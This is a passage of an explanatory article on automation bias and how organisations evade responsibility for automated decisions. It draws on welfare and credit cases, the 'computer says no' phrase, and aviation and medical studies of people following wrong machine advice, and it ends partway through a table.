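# Automation bias and the abdication of responsibility to automated decision systems

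## What automation bias is

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for themselves, even when other available information contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in the 1990s, mainly among pilots, and researchers have since studied it in medicine, public administration and work with chatbots. A related problem arises when someone complains about a wrong result. The people who work with the system can blame the machine, and the complaint may never reach anyone who has to answer it. Critics call this the abdication of responsibility to an automated system.

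A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling in the case. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, adds that her credit score was good. A clerk who reads a refusal like this from a screen cannot explain it, because another company did the calculation, and cannot change it either. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

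Clerks in public offices can face the same problem. Software calculates monthly awards of Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In *Computer says 'no!'*, a report for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, Howes and Jones (2019) found that staff on the benefit's helpline did not always have access to the full calculation. One payment statement they reproduce lists a rent of £650 and a housing payment of £499.84, without explaining the £150.16 difference. A man whose claim was refused waited more than two months for written reasons, until a benefits adviser helped him escalate a complaint. Howes and Jones worked from cases that advisers had sent in because something had gone wrong, so their evidence helps explain how claimants are left without explanations but gives little indication of how often this happens.

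Staff who have no explanation for a decision sometimes guess at one. In the High Court's *Shakoor v The Secretary of State for Work & Pensions* (2026), the judge quotes a May 2024 telephone call in which a tenant asked why the department had begun paying part of her benefit straight to her landlord, the local council. The official replied, "Perhaps they just put that request through for most of their tenants?" and added that no correspondence about arrears was visible. The department later accepted that the decision had been unlawful.

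Departments can find automated systems hard to change, too. When claimants went to court over how Universal Credit counted their earnings, the department replied that reworking the computer system would cost at least £7.35 million, and that the only alternative was for officers to do more of the calculation by hand. *Fatally upsetting the computer*, an article on the litigation, takes the £7.35 million figure from the judgment.

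### Where "computer says no" comes from

The British stock phrase for this is "computer says no". The BBC sketch show *Little Britain* made it famous, with David Walliams playing a bank clerk named Carol Beer from 2004. In *Their profit… whose loss?*, an article on the banks, the journalist Fraser describes the sketch. A customer asks for a £2,000 loan, and Carol types something into her terminal and reads out the three words. She gives the same answer when the customer asks for a smaller loan and then for the manager. Fraser thought the sketch was funny because it was close to many viewers' own experience.

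The phrase is older than the sketch. A short East German film from 1970 was titled *Der Computer sagt: Nein*. According to the synopsis in *Our Time*, a catalogue entry from a UMass film library, an expert from Moscow and another from Berlin work together to deliver an amplifier to Radio Havana faster than a computer had calculated was possible. The film's characters defy the computer, whereas the joke in the 2004 sketch is that the clerk doesn't even try.

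Lawyers then took up the phrase. In a footnote to *Computer says "no"*, the Australian barrister Hogan-Doran (2017) explained it as a customer-service attitude in which staff make decisions based on what the computer shows, without apparent common sense, and do less for the customer than they could. Her article is about government, where relying on a computer raises the legal question of who made the decision. She repeats the Australian judge Melissa Perry's list of candidates: the programmer, the policy-maker, the authorised official and the computer itself. Australia's Migration Act treats a decision that a computer program makes under the minister's arrangements as the minister's own.

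Campaigners have also used the phrase. The Child Poverty Action Group chose it for a second report, *Computer says 'No!'*, on the obstacles claimants meet when they challenge a decision. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, used *Computer says no* (2025) as the title of an appeal for stories about automated decisions in health care and welfare. The sketch mocks a clerk who could help but won't, whereas the campaigners mostly object to organisations that give the clerk no means of helping.

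### The basic terms

In everyday use, "automation bias" covers several things that researchers and lawyers distinguish. Each can occur in a bank's loan office.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Following an automated output in place of one's own checking, even when other available information contradicts it | A clerk refuses a loan because of a low score, although the payslips on the desk show that the score used the wrong income |
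| Automation complacency | Checking a system too little because it usually works | After a year without a visible mistake, the clerk stops opening the payslips |
| Commission error | Doing what the system wrongly recommends | The clerk turns away a sound applicant whom the system marked as a bad risk |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not flag it | The clerk approves a forged application because no warning appeared |
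| Decision aid | A system that recommends, while a person formally decides | The screen shows "refuse" as advice, and the clerk makes the decision |
| Automated decision | A decision that takes effect without a person deciding the individual case | The bank's website rejects an application in seconds, and no employee sees it |
| Override | A person's decision to depart from the system's output | The clerk grants the loan against the advice |
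| Human in the loop | An arrangement in which a person must approve, or can change, an output before it takes effect | No refusal letter goes out until the clerk approves it |
| Accountability | Being obliged to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences | The clerk must justify the refusal to a superior who can discipline staff |

Automation bias, by definition, occurs only when the user has other information available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes users relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". A helpline worker who cannot open the calculation has no such information to discount. That worker may be unable to help the caller, but the problem is not automation bias, and a course on scepticism would not fix it.

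The same condition shapes how researchers measure the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits the term to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka and describes a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. This measure counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer, so it excludes people who would have been wrong without the machine. It works only for commission errors. An omission error involves no wrong advice to follow, so an experimenter has to compare people who have the system with people who work without it.

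The user does not have to be human. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the vocabulary of automation bias to a language model that uses a conventional scanning program to look for security flaws in code, and examines whether the model relies too much on the scanner when it reports that code is safe.

Following a machine is not in itself a mistake. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cites research in which doctors became more accurate when they used AI to assess heart scans. The mistakes are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right ones. Older research on human factors calls these misuse and disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause disuse. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance across human-AI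 systems, though the setting made a large difference. Automation bias should therefore not be treated as people's default behaviour. It can still be the more harmful error, and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes it as often the more dangerous of the two.

Legal writers tend to use "automated decision-making" broadly. Sales includes simple computerised decision trees that guide an official step by step. The Australian Ombudsman's definition of an automated system, quoted in Huggins (2021), covers software that automates "part or all" of an administrative decision. This broad usage suits lawyers asking whether an official had the power to use the software. It is too broad for studying automation bias because it includes fully automated decisions, which have no user who could be biased.

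A decision aid can become an automated decision in practice even while a person still operates it. The clearest example is *Roberts*, a High Court case of January 2025 about landlords who asked the benefits department to pay them directly out of their tenants' Universal Credit. *Universal Credit rent deductions scheme declared unlawful by High Court* (2025), a summary by Garden Court North, the chambers of the claimant's barrister, describes how officials entered certain information into a program, which then gave them the outcome. Officials could in theory have ignored the outcome and used their discretion, but in practice they followed it, and the chambers call the program "in effect a highly directive policy". The department struggled to explain the process and gave the court four successive accounts of it.

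### Automation bias and algorithmic bias

Automation bias is a fault in the user of a system, who accepts its outputs without the checking they need. It can be confused with algorithmic bias, a fault in the outputs themselves, where a system treats some group of people unfairly, for instance because it learned from skewed data. A clerk who accepts a system's mistakes without checking shows automation bias even if the system treats every group fairly. A recruiter who notices that a hiring program marks down minority applicants, and overrules it, is dealing with algorithmic bias but does not show automation bias.

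A biased program does the most damage when its human reviewer defers to it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* adds such a reviewer to the same hiring program. The employer added the reviewer to prevent discrimination, but each discriminatory output now goes through with a person's approval, and the reviewer may even make the bias worse.

A careful reviewer would not necessarily detect algorithmic bias. Sales points out that when a system is opaque, discrimination may be very hard to detect until the system has made a substantial number of decisions and a pattern can appear. Someone who conscientiously checks one application at a time could still miss it. Finding the bias largely requires looking at decisions in bulk, so a reviewer appointed to find it case by case may be unable to do so.

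### Deferring to the machine and escaping responsibility

A user defers to a system before a decision takes effect, by accepting an answer they could have checked. People escape responsibility afterwards, when nobody has to explain the result to someone who can impose consequences. The two often occur together, so one catchphrase can describe both, but each can occur alone.

| | Someone has to answer for the result | Nobody has to answer for the result |
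|---|---|---|
| **The user defers** | A lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented, and the court punishes the lawyer | An official follows the screen without looking at the file, and the claimant finds no one who can explain or change the outcome |
| **The user does not defer** | A doctor checks a system's suggestion, rejects it and answers for the treatment | A manager who has already decided to dismiss an employee cites a low performance score as the reason |

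The lawyer trusted the machine but was still responsible for the result. English courts have seen this problem in real filings, and Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026) lists the 2025 *Ayinde* case among recent examples of AI use that went wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a review of research across several fields, reports that over-reliance typically arises without any intent to offload responsibility.

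The manager, by contrast, uses the output as a pretext for a decision he has already made. He is an invented example, and real ones would be hard to document because a pretext hides the motive. In principle, though, we could distinguish him from the lawyer by asking what each would have done if the output had been different. The lawyer would have filed different citations, whereas the manager would have found another reason for the same decision.

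Real motives are more mixed than that. *The 'airport effect' that's ruining modern life* (2026), an opinion column in The Spectator, connects "computer says no" with what behavioural scientists call defensive decision-making, where people choose what will be easiest to defend and care less about how it turns out. The column offers no data, but it adds that the urge is often unconscious. If so, an official may follow a score partly out of trust and partly to avoid blame, without knowing how much each motive matters. It is therefore safer to define escape by whether anyone has to answer for the decision than by what the official intended.

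Responsibility can also be lost when no user has deferred to the system. An Irish Times columnist found their personal Gmail account blocked for spam they had not sent. Google's message attributed the block to "automatic processing", and Google rejected several appeals without giving a reason. The columnist then wrote to Google's press office, and the account was working again by the end of the day. Evidently someone at Google could override the system, but the appeal form did not reach that person. The columnist still had some sympathy for Google, reasoning that only an automated system is practical with so many customers and that detailed reasons would help real spammers evade it.

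Both problems arose in public law long before it had to deal with software. Sales explains that when legislation gives a decision to a particular person, that person may not simply hand it on, because they would then not be making the decision and may "shuffle off responsibility and accountability". One of his examples is a Home Secretary who rubber-stamped other people's advice. Courts could treat that as a single wrong, since the minister who failed to decide was also the one who should have answered for the decision.

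Automation bias and the abdication of responsibility to automated systems need different remedies. Requiring a named official to sign every refusal gives the applicant someone to hold to account, but the official may still sign without reading. More careful checking would reduce wrong refusals, but an applicant who receives one still needs a reason and a way to reach someone who can change the decision.

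## How the bias was found and explained

Measuring omission errors requires a comparison group that works without the automated system, because a pilot who misses a failing gauge when an automated monitor gives no alarm might have missed it anyway. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with such a group. Aviation Today, a trade publication, described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, gives the procedure and scores in more detail.

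### Eighty students and a fallible aid

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, sitting alone at a screen with four parts. In the first part, they continuously used a joystick to keep a symbol of their aircraft lined up with a moving circle. The second showed the aircraft crossing a map, and they pressed a button whenever it passed a red or blue marker. The third held four gauges. If a gauge went into its red zone, they had to press its button, but if three went red together, they had to press a reset button instead. For half of the students, the fourth part showed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which announced each marker or gauge event and recommended a response.

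The flights contained 100 such events, and the aid handled 88 of them correctly. On six it gave no message although something needed a response, so a student who waited for a prompt would make an omission error. On the other six it recommended a response that the map or the gauges contradicted, so a student who obeyed would make a commission error. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could miss events and give faulty advice, and that the other instruments were always right. Afterwards, every student with an aid remembered that the instruments had been accurate, so any of them who saw the aid and a gauge disagree knew to believe the gauge.

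Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations. Only one of them rejected all six, and 23 per cent followed all six.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
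| 6 events on which the aid gave no message | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave wrong advice | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The figures in the two middle rows come from subtraction. In the abstract of the published article, Skitka and colleagues wrote that the students without the aid "out-performed" those who had it, but this was true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better. They gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it didn't. Each correct message therefore added about 0.13 of a correct response, and each failure removed about 0.52. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, an aid like this would stop being useful once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation counts all events equally, though, and missing an engine fire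 is much more serious than missing a position report.

For the six unflagged events, Skitka counted any button press as noticing, even the wrong button, whereas the 88 ordinary events needed the correct response. This leniency may partly explain why the students without the aid did so much better on the six (97 per cent) than on the 88 (82 per cent). It doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, because the same rule applied to both.

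The aid did not free its users to do better at anything else. Their joystick work was no more accurate, and they found the experiment just as difficult as the other students did. Something needed a response about every 40 seconds, and the students without the aid, who spent just as long at the same screen, noticed nearly everything that the others missed, so boredom is a poor explanation for the missed events. The aid failed to announce only six events in more than an hour, so a student who had begun to watch the message box instead of the gauges had few chances to find out that this wasn't enough.

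### What the students reported afterwards

Aviation Today interviewed Skitka and listed four possible reasons for the errors. People prefer the least mental effort. They try less hard when they share work, which psychologists call social loafing, and a computer can take the place of a colleague. They feel less responsible for a task they share. They also tend to obey authority, and they may treat a computer as an authority if they assume it is cleverer than they are.

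The questionnaire that the students filled in after the last flight gives little support to the idea that they obeyed the aid because they thought it was always right. On average they guessed that it had announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its recommendations were correct, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent. The questionnaire is less useful for judging effort. Both groups reported trying equally hard, but the questions were about improving their joystick work and responding faster, not about whether they had checked a gauge before obeying a message.

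The most suggestive answers were about responsibility. The students rated how far they agreed with two statements, one about the gauges and one about the map, that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the task. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in errors associated with the answers, about 19 per cent for omissions and 44 per cent for commissions.

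Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 39 students. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.14 to 0.66 for omission errors and from 0.43 to 0.81 for commission errors, so they overlap too much to show that off-loading matters more for one kind of error than for the other. A bigger problem is that the students answered after an hour of flying. A student who had followed the aid throughout might agree that she had off-loaded the task simply because she remembered doing so, and her answer would then describe her behaviour without explaining it. "Responsibility" here also means only the job of watching the gauges. Nobody in this experiment had to answer for a wrong button press, so the correlations cannot be used to determine whether people hand a task to a machine to escape blame.

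Skitka seems to have misread one of her own results. She writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she finds the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". Her table of correlations shows the opposite. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid missed events or gave wrong directives made fewer errors. For estimates of wrong directives, the correlations were −0.35 with omission errors and −0.44 with commission errors. For estimates of missed events, they were −0.32 and −0.28, too weak to be statistically significant in so small a group. Unless she had reversed the scale, the students who thought the aid least reliable did best, and the contradiction disappears. A misreading would not be the document's only slip, since it also gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unflagged events as 65 per cent, although 2.44 misses out of six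 leave 59 per cent.

Even the corrected result is weaker evidence for scepticism than it looks. A student who obeyed all six wrong directives without looking at a gauge had no way of knowing that they were wrong, and would naturally rate the aid highly. Students who checked the gauges would have seen the aid fail and come to doubt it, although some may have checked because they already doubted it.

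### Failing to look, or looking and not believing

A student who obeyed a wrong message may have pressed the button without looking at the gauges, or she may have seen that the needle was in its normal range and decided that the computer knew better. Her score would be the same either way, but the remedy would differ. A designer can help people who don't look by putting the contrary evidence in front of them. A better display will do little for people who see the evidence and discount it, and Skitka thought it might be impossible to construct a remedy for them.

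She tried to separate the two with three studies on paper. In each, students read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and she checked that they understood what each source recommended. They then made a series of choices while the stated reliability of each source varied, usually among 50, 80 and 90 per cent. Because both sources were on the page, nobody could fail to look at either. A choice that followed the computer scored +1 and one that followed the gauges scored −1, so a group with no preference would average zero.

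In the aeroplane study, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The average score was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, whether the nearest airport was close or far. When the two sources were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference.

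The individual scores behind that average clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. Skitka gave all the students personality tests to see which traits went with each tendency. Closed-mindedness correlated with following the computer in the aeroplane study, intolerance of ambiguity in the car study and a liking for order in the nuclear study. Each correlation was weak and appeared in only one study. With so many traits tested, chance is a reasonable explanation.

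The car and nuclear studies addressed a flaw in the flight experiment. In that experiment, the aid's wrong messages had always recommended an action, while the gauges generally called for a different action or none. Students who obeyed the aid might have simply preferred to act, without particularly trusting computers. In the car study, 69 students imagined driving home late when either the computer or the gauges indicated that the engine was overheating and the other source indicated no problem. In the nuclear study, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a reactor on the same kind of conflicting evidence. Neither group favoured the computer overall, with averages of −0.01 and 0.04. But both tended to follow whichever source recommended action, sometimes even when it was the less reliable one. Students in the car study were more willing to stop in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous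 one, and those in the nuclear study were more willing to shut the reactor down when a mistake could release radioactivity.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they stop looking too soon, which she called a "short-circuited analysis". The scenarios are evidence against a general reverence for computers, but applying her conclusion to the flight simulator is less certain, because no one recorded what the students looked at. The readers of the scenarios also had percentages to compare, with no joystick to hold and no real engine to lose. Her inference is still plausible, because the students in the simulator knew that their gauges were always right and had even less reason to discount them. However, some of the 3.92 commission errors may have come from a taste for action, since pressing a button in a simulator does no harm, much like stopping the car on a safe street.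 That taste cannot explain the omission errors, because those students pressed nothing.

Philosophers have since taken up the same distinction. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call automation bias "weak" when a user follows a system without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, and "strong" when the user knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway. If Skitka was right, her students showed the weak form. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this form as similar to complacency and plausibly a kind of negligence, so where a user was looking can affect how much blame the user deserves.

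### Bainbridge's ironies

Skitka's students used their aid for about an hour. People who supervise an automatic system for years face further problems, many of which Bainbridge (1983) had described in *Ironies of Automation* well before the flight experiment. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where engineers had automated routine control and kept a human operator for abnormal conditions. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to get rid of them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

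Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. The classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

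She also saw a contradiction in the operator's job. The plant has a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than an operator can and takes more into account. The operator therefore can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Yet if human judgement was not good enough to make these decisions, there is little reason to rely on it to approve them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her argument is strong where checking means redoing the computer's work, but weaker where independent evidence is available, as in Skitka's simulator, where a glance at a gauge was enough. Similarly, a loan clerk who cannot recalculate a credit score can still see that it was based on the wrong income.

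Taking over requires skill, and Bainbridge argued that operators lose skill by not using it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level quickly, with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. He may then struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He also usually takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than an ordinary shift.

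Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people more easily retrieve what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot fully replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. In manual plants, operators might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time for this and must act on very little information. The system may even have hidden the fault by compensating for a drift until it no longer could, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

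Some operators resisted giving up control. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on their skills and with how unpleasant it is to have a job that is very boring but carries great responsibility.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument and reports no experiment of its own. Bainbridge cites studies showing differences between experienced and inexperienced operators, but none that followed operators as their skill declined. To support her claim about that decline, she relies on the general observation that physical skills deteriorate without practice.

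### Trust and attention

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley asked what leads people to over-rely or under-rely on automation, which they called misuse and disuse. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the technology. Bainbridge's arbitrary collection of leftover jobs fits this description. Parasuraman and Riley also thought abuse could encourage misuse and disuse, so some of what looks like a user's failing starts with the person who designed or bought the system.

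The false alarms that drive people to disuse often arise because designers overlook how rare the problem is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of faults but also sounds on 1 per cent of healthy flights. Over 1,000 flights it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. A crew that learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience. The alarm's sensitivity affects misuse as well as disuse. If the designer makes it less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will miss more real faults, and a crew that has come to rely on it will probably miss them too.

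In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) explained both errors in terms of trust. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something or someone will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. A person can have one without the other, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot but has no time to engage it. Overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, tends to produce misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. Distrust tends to produce disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers.

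Lee and See hold that good trust follows a system's real abilities, and they distinguish several ways in which it can fail to do so. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the level of ability. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability changes. If a system's accuracy falls from 95 to 60 per cent and the user's confidence hardly changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A loan clerk with specific trust might accept the credit score for salaried applicants but doubt it for the self-employed. To judge a system this way, people need to know how well it has performed, how it works and what its designers built it to do, because a user who knows only its record has to wait for failures to learn its limits.

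The behaviour of Skitka's students suggests that calibrating trust to an aid's reliability is not enough. They rated the aid about 81 per cent accurate when the correct figure was 94. This is distrust by Lee and See's definition and should have led to disuse, yet the students followed most of the aid's wrong recommendations. They gave their ratings only at the end, and may have trusted it more while they were flying. But even someone who knows that an aid fails six times in 100 can miss all six failures, because an accurate rating doesn't show which messages are wrong. The students could find that out only by checking the gauges.

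How much people say they trust machines does not reliably predict their behaviour either. Lee and See describe an experiment from 1993 in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4 per cent of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

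Researchers had generally treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model that moved the emphasis from trust to attention. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

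This explanation fits the flight simulator results. The joystick needed constant attention and the aid seemed to be monitoring the gauges, so students who had the aid paid the gauges less attention. Students without the aid had the same joystick and still noticed the gauges, which suggests that a heavy workload causes problems mainly when a machine can take over some of the monitoring. Users in this position may rely on the machine just because the other task is more pressing, even if they don't think highly of it.

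Skitka's two explanations, failing to look and refusing to believe, also leave out failures of attention, in which people look at a reading without taking it in. Later laboratory experiments suggest that some users skip the check, some look without noticing the contradiction, and some notice it but follow the machine anyway. Putting the evidence on the screen should help the first group but may do little for the other two.

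### Why a more reliable system can be harder to supervise

As a system becomes more reliable, its user finds fewer failures and so looks for them less often. Bainbridge thought that operators would not monitor a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Those who do keep watching face the vigilance problem, which gets worse as failures become rarer. Operators also get less practice at diagnosing faults and taking over. The failures that remain may be harder to recognise, because engineers tend to fix the ones they understand.

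When users catch an automated system's error, they trust the system less and check it more, at least for a while. An error that nobody catches looks to the user like another success, so a user who rarely checks can become more confident in a system as it fails. This is one reason to be careful when such a user says that a system "has never let me down".

People can still be better off with a more reliable system, even if they watch it less closely. The outcome depends on how many errors get past both the machine and the person, which is the number of machine failures multiplied by the share that the person misses. Skitka's aid failed to announce six events in 100, and the students using it missed 41 per cent of those, so about 2.5 errors got through. If engineers halved the failures to three but users relaxed and missed 90 per cent of them, about 2.7 errors would get through, slightly more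 than before. If engineers reduced the failures to two, fewer errors would get through than in Skitka's study, even if users missed both.

The flight experiment kept reliability fixed, so finding out how much users relax as it improves requires experiments that vary it. The arithmetic does show that people can cancel out a moderate improvement by checking much less, whereas a very large one reduces the total number of uncaught errors however little they check. The few errors that get through may still be serious, and they will reach a person who is out of practice and not expecting them.

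Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms learn about the process as they work, but those whose system almost never needs them have to learn elsewhere, such as on a simulator. Training for unknown faults also has to teach general strategies, because nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault.

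## How often experts accept wrong advice

The students Skitka tested had gauges that were always right, so she could treat every wrong message they followed as an error they could have avoided by glancing at the gauges. Experts who read scans or mark exams have no such reliable check. They use their own judgment, which may also be wrong, and they would often have reached the machine's answer without it. To measure how often wrong advice misleads experts, researchers need to know what the experts would have decided alone.

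### What to count

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and decides whether each one shows disease. She then sees an AI's answers and may change her own. Her first answers and the AI's are each right on 80 scans, though not the same 80.

| Doctor's first answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 scans: she keeps her answer on all of them | 15 scans: she switches to the wrong answer on 3 |
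| Wrong | 15 scans: she switches to the right answer on 6 | 5 scans: she keeps her answer on all of them |

Her final answers match the AI's on 79 scans, but her first answers already matched on 70, so the agreement mostly reflects how often two competent readers reach the same conclusion. Counting only her agreement with wrong advice also overstates her deference. She ends up sharing eight of the AI's 20 wrong answers, but she had made five of those mistakes before she saw the AI's answers.

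The advice did harm on the three scans where she gave up a correct answer. Those are 3 per cent of all the scans, just under 4 per cent of the scans she first got right, and 20 per cent of the 15 scans on which she was right and the AI was wrong. The 20 per cent figure is the best guide to how easily wrong advice sways her, because it could overturn a correct answer only on those 15 scans. Her switching rate, nine of the 30 scans where she and the AI disagreed, is less useful because six of those switches were improvements.

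The doctor also relied on the AI too little. It could have corrected her on 15 scans, but she ignored its advice on nine of them. She finished with 83 right answers, but would have had 95 if she had made every helpful switch and no harmful one.

For numerical estimates, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who first estimates 20, sees advice of 40 and settles on 30 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, people on average move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, although moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is honest and independent. The weight measures how much the advice influenced someone but not whether that influence was justified.

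### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an experiment with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a figure laboratories need before they run certain genetic tests. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimates shown. The AI was a working system that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because 25 per cent is the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing.

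The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67 of them, an expert who had first disagreed with the AI about the threshold changed to agree with it. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper's headline rate of automation bias, 7 per cent, is 38 divided by 560, so it corresponds to the 3 per cent in the doctor's example. In many of the 560 cases, the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among the cases where wrong advice could have overturned a correct answer, so the 7 per cent does not mean that the experts resisted wrong advice 93 per cent of the time.

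Some of the 38 reversals and 29 corrections may have had little to do with the AI. No comparison group judged the images twice without it, and an expert who estimates 27 per cent one week might well estimate 23 per cent two weeks later.

The AI's advice reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to about 12. But of the experts who crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, more switched to the wrong side than to the right one. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample passes the threshold might therefore not have benefited at all.

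The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Reversals were equally common with and without it, at 19 in 280 estimates each. The reversed estimates were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference could easily be chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely. There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its answer. More experienced experts relied on it less. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a user's confidence is poor evidence of independent checking.

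An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on a standard breast imaging scale. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI, but the researchers had chosen which suggestions would be wrong. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

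| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists scored 60 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right. They made no readings without advice, so it is unclear how much of that gap came from wrong advice lowering their scores and how much from correct advice raising them. If they would have scored 60 per cent alone, wrong advice lowered their score by about 40 points and correct advice raised it by about 20. If they would have scored 40 per cent, those two figures are reversed. The gap was smaller for the very experienced readers, although there were only five of them. Ten correct suggestions came first, which may have taught the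 readers to trust the system, and nearly a third of the suggestions that followed were wrong.

The experts in those two experiments never learned how their patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants did. The 223 participants were recruited online and said they were physicians. Each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant chose whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

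The classification was unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
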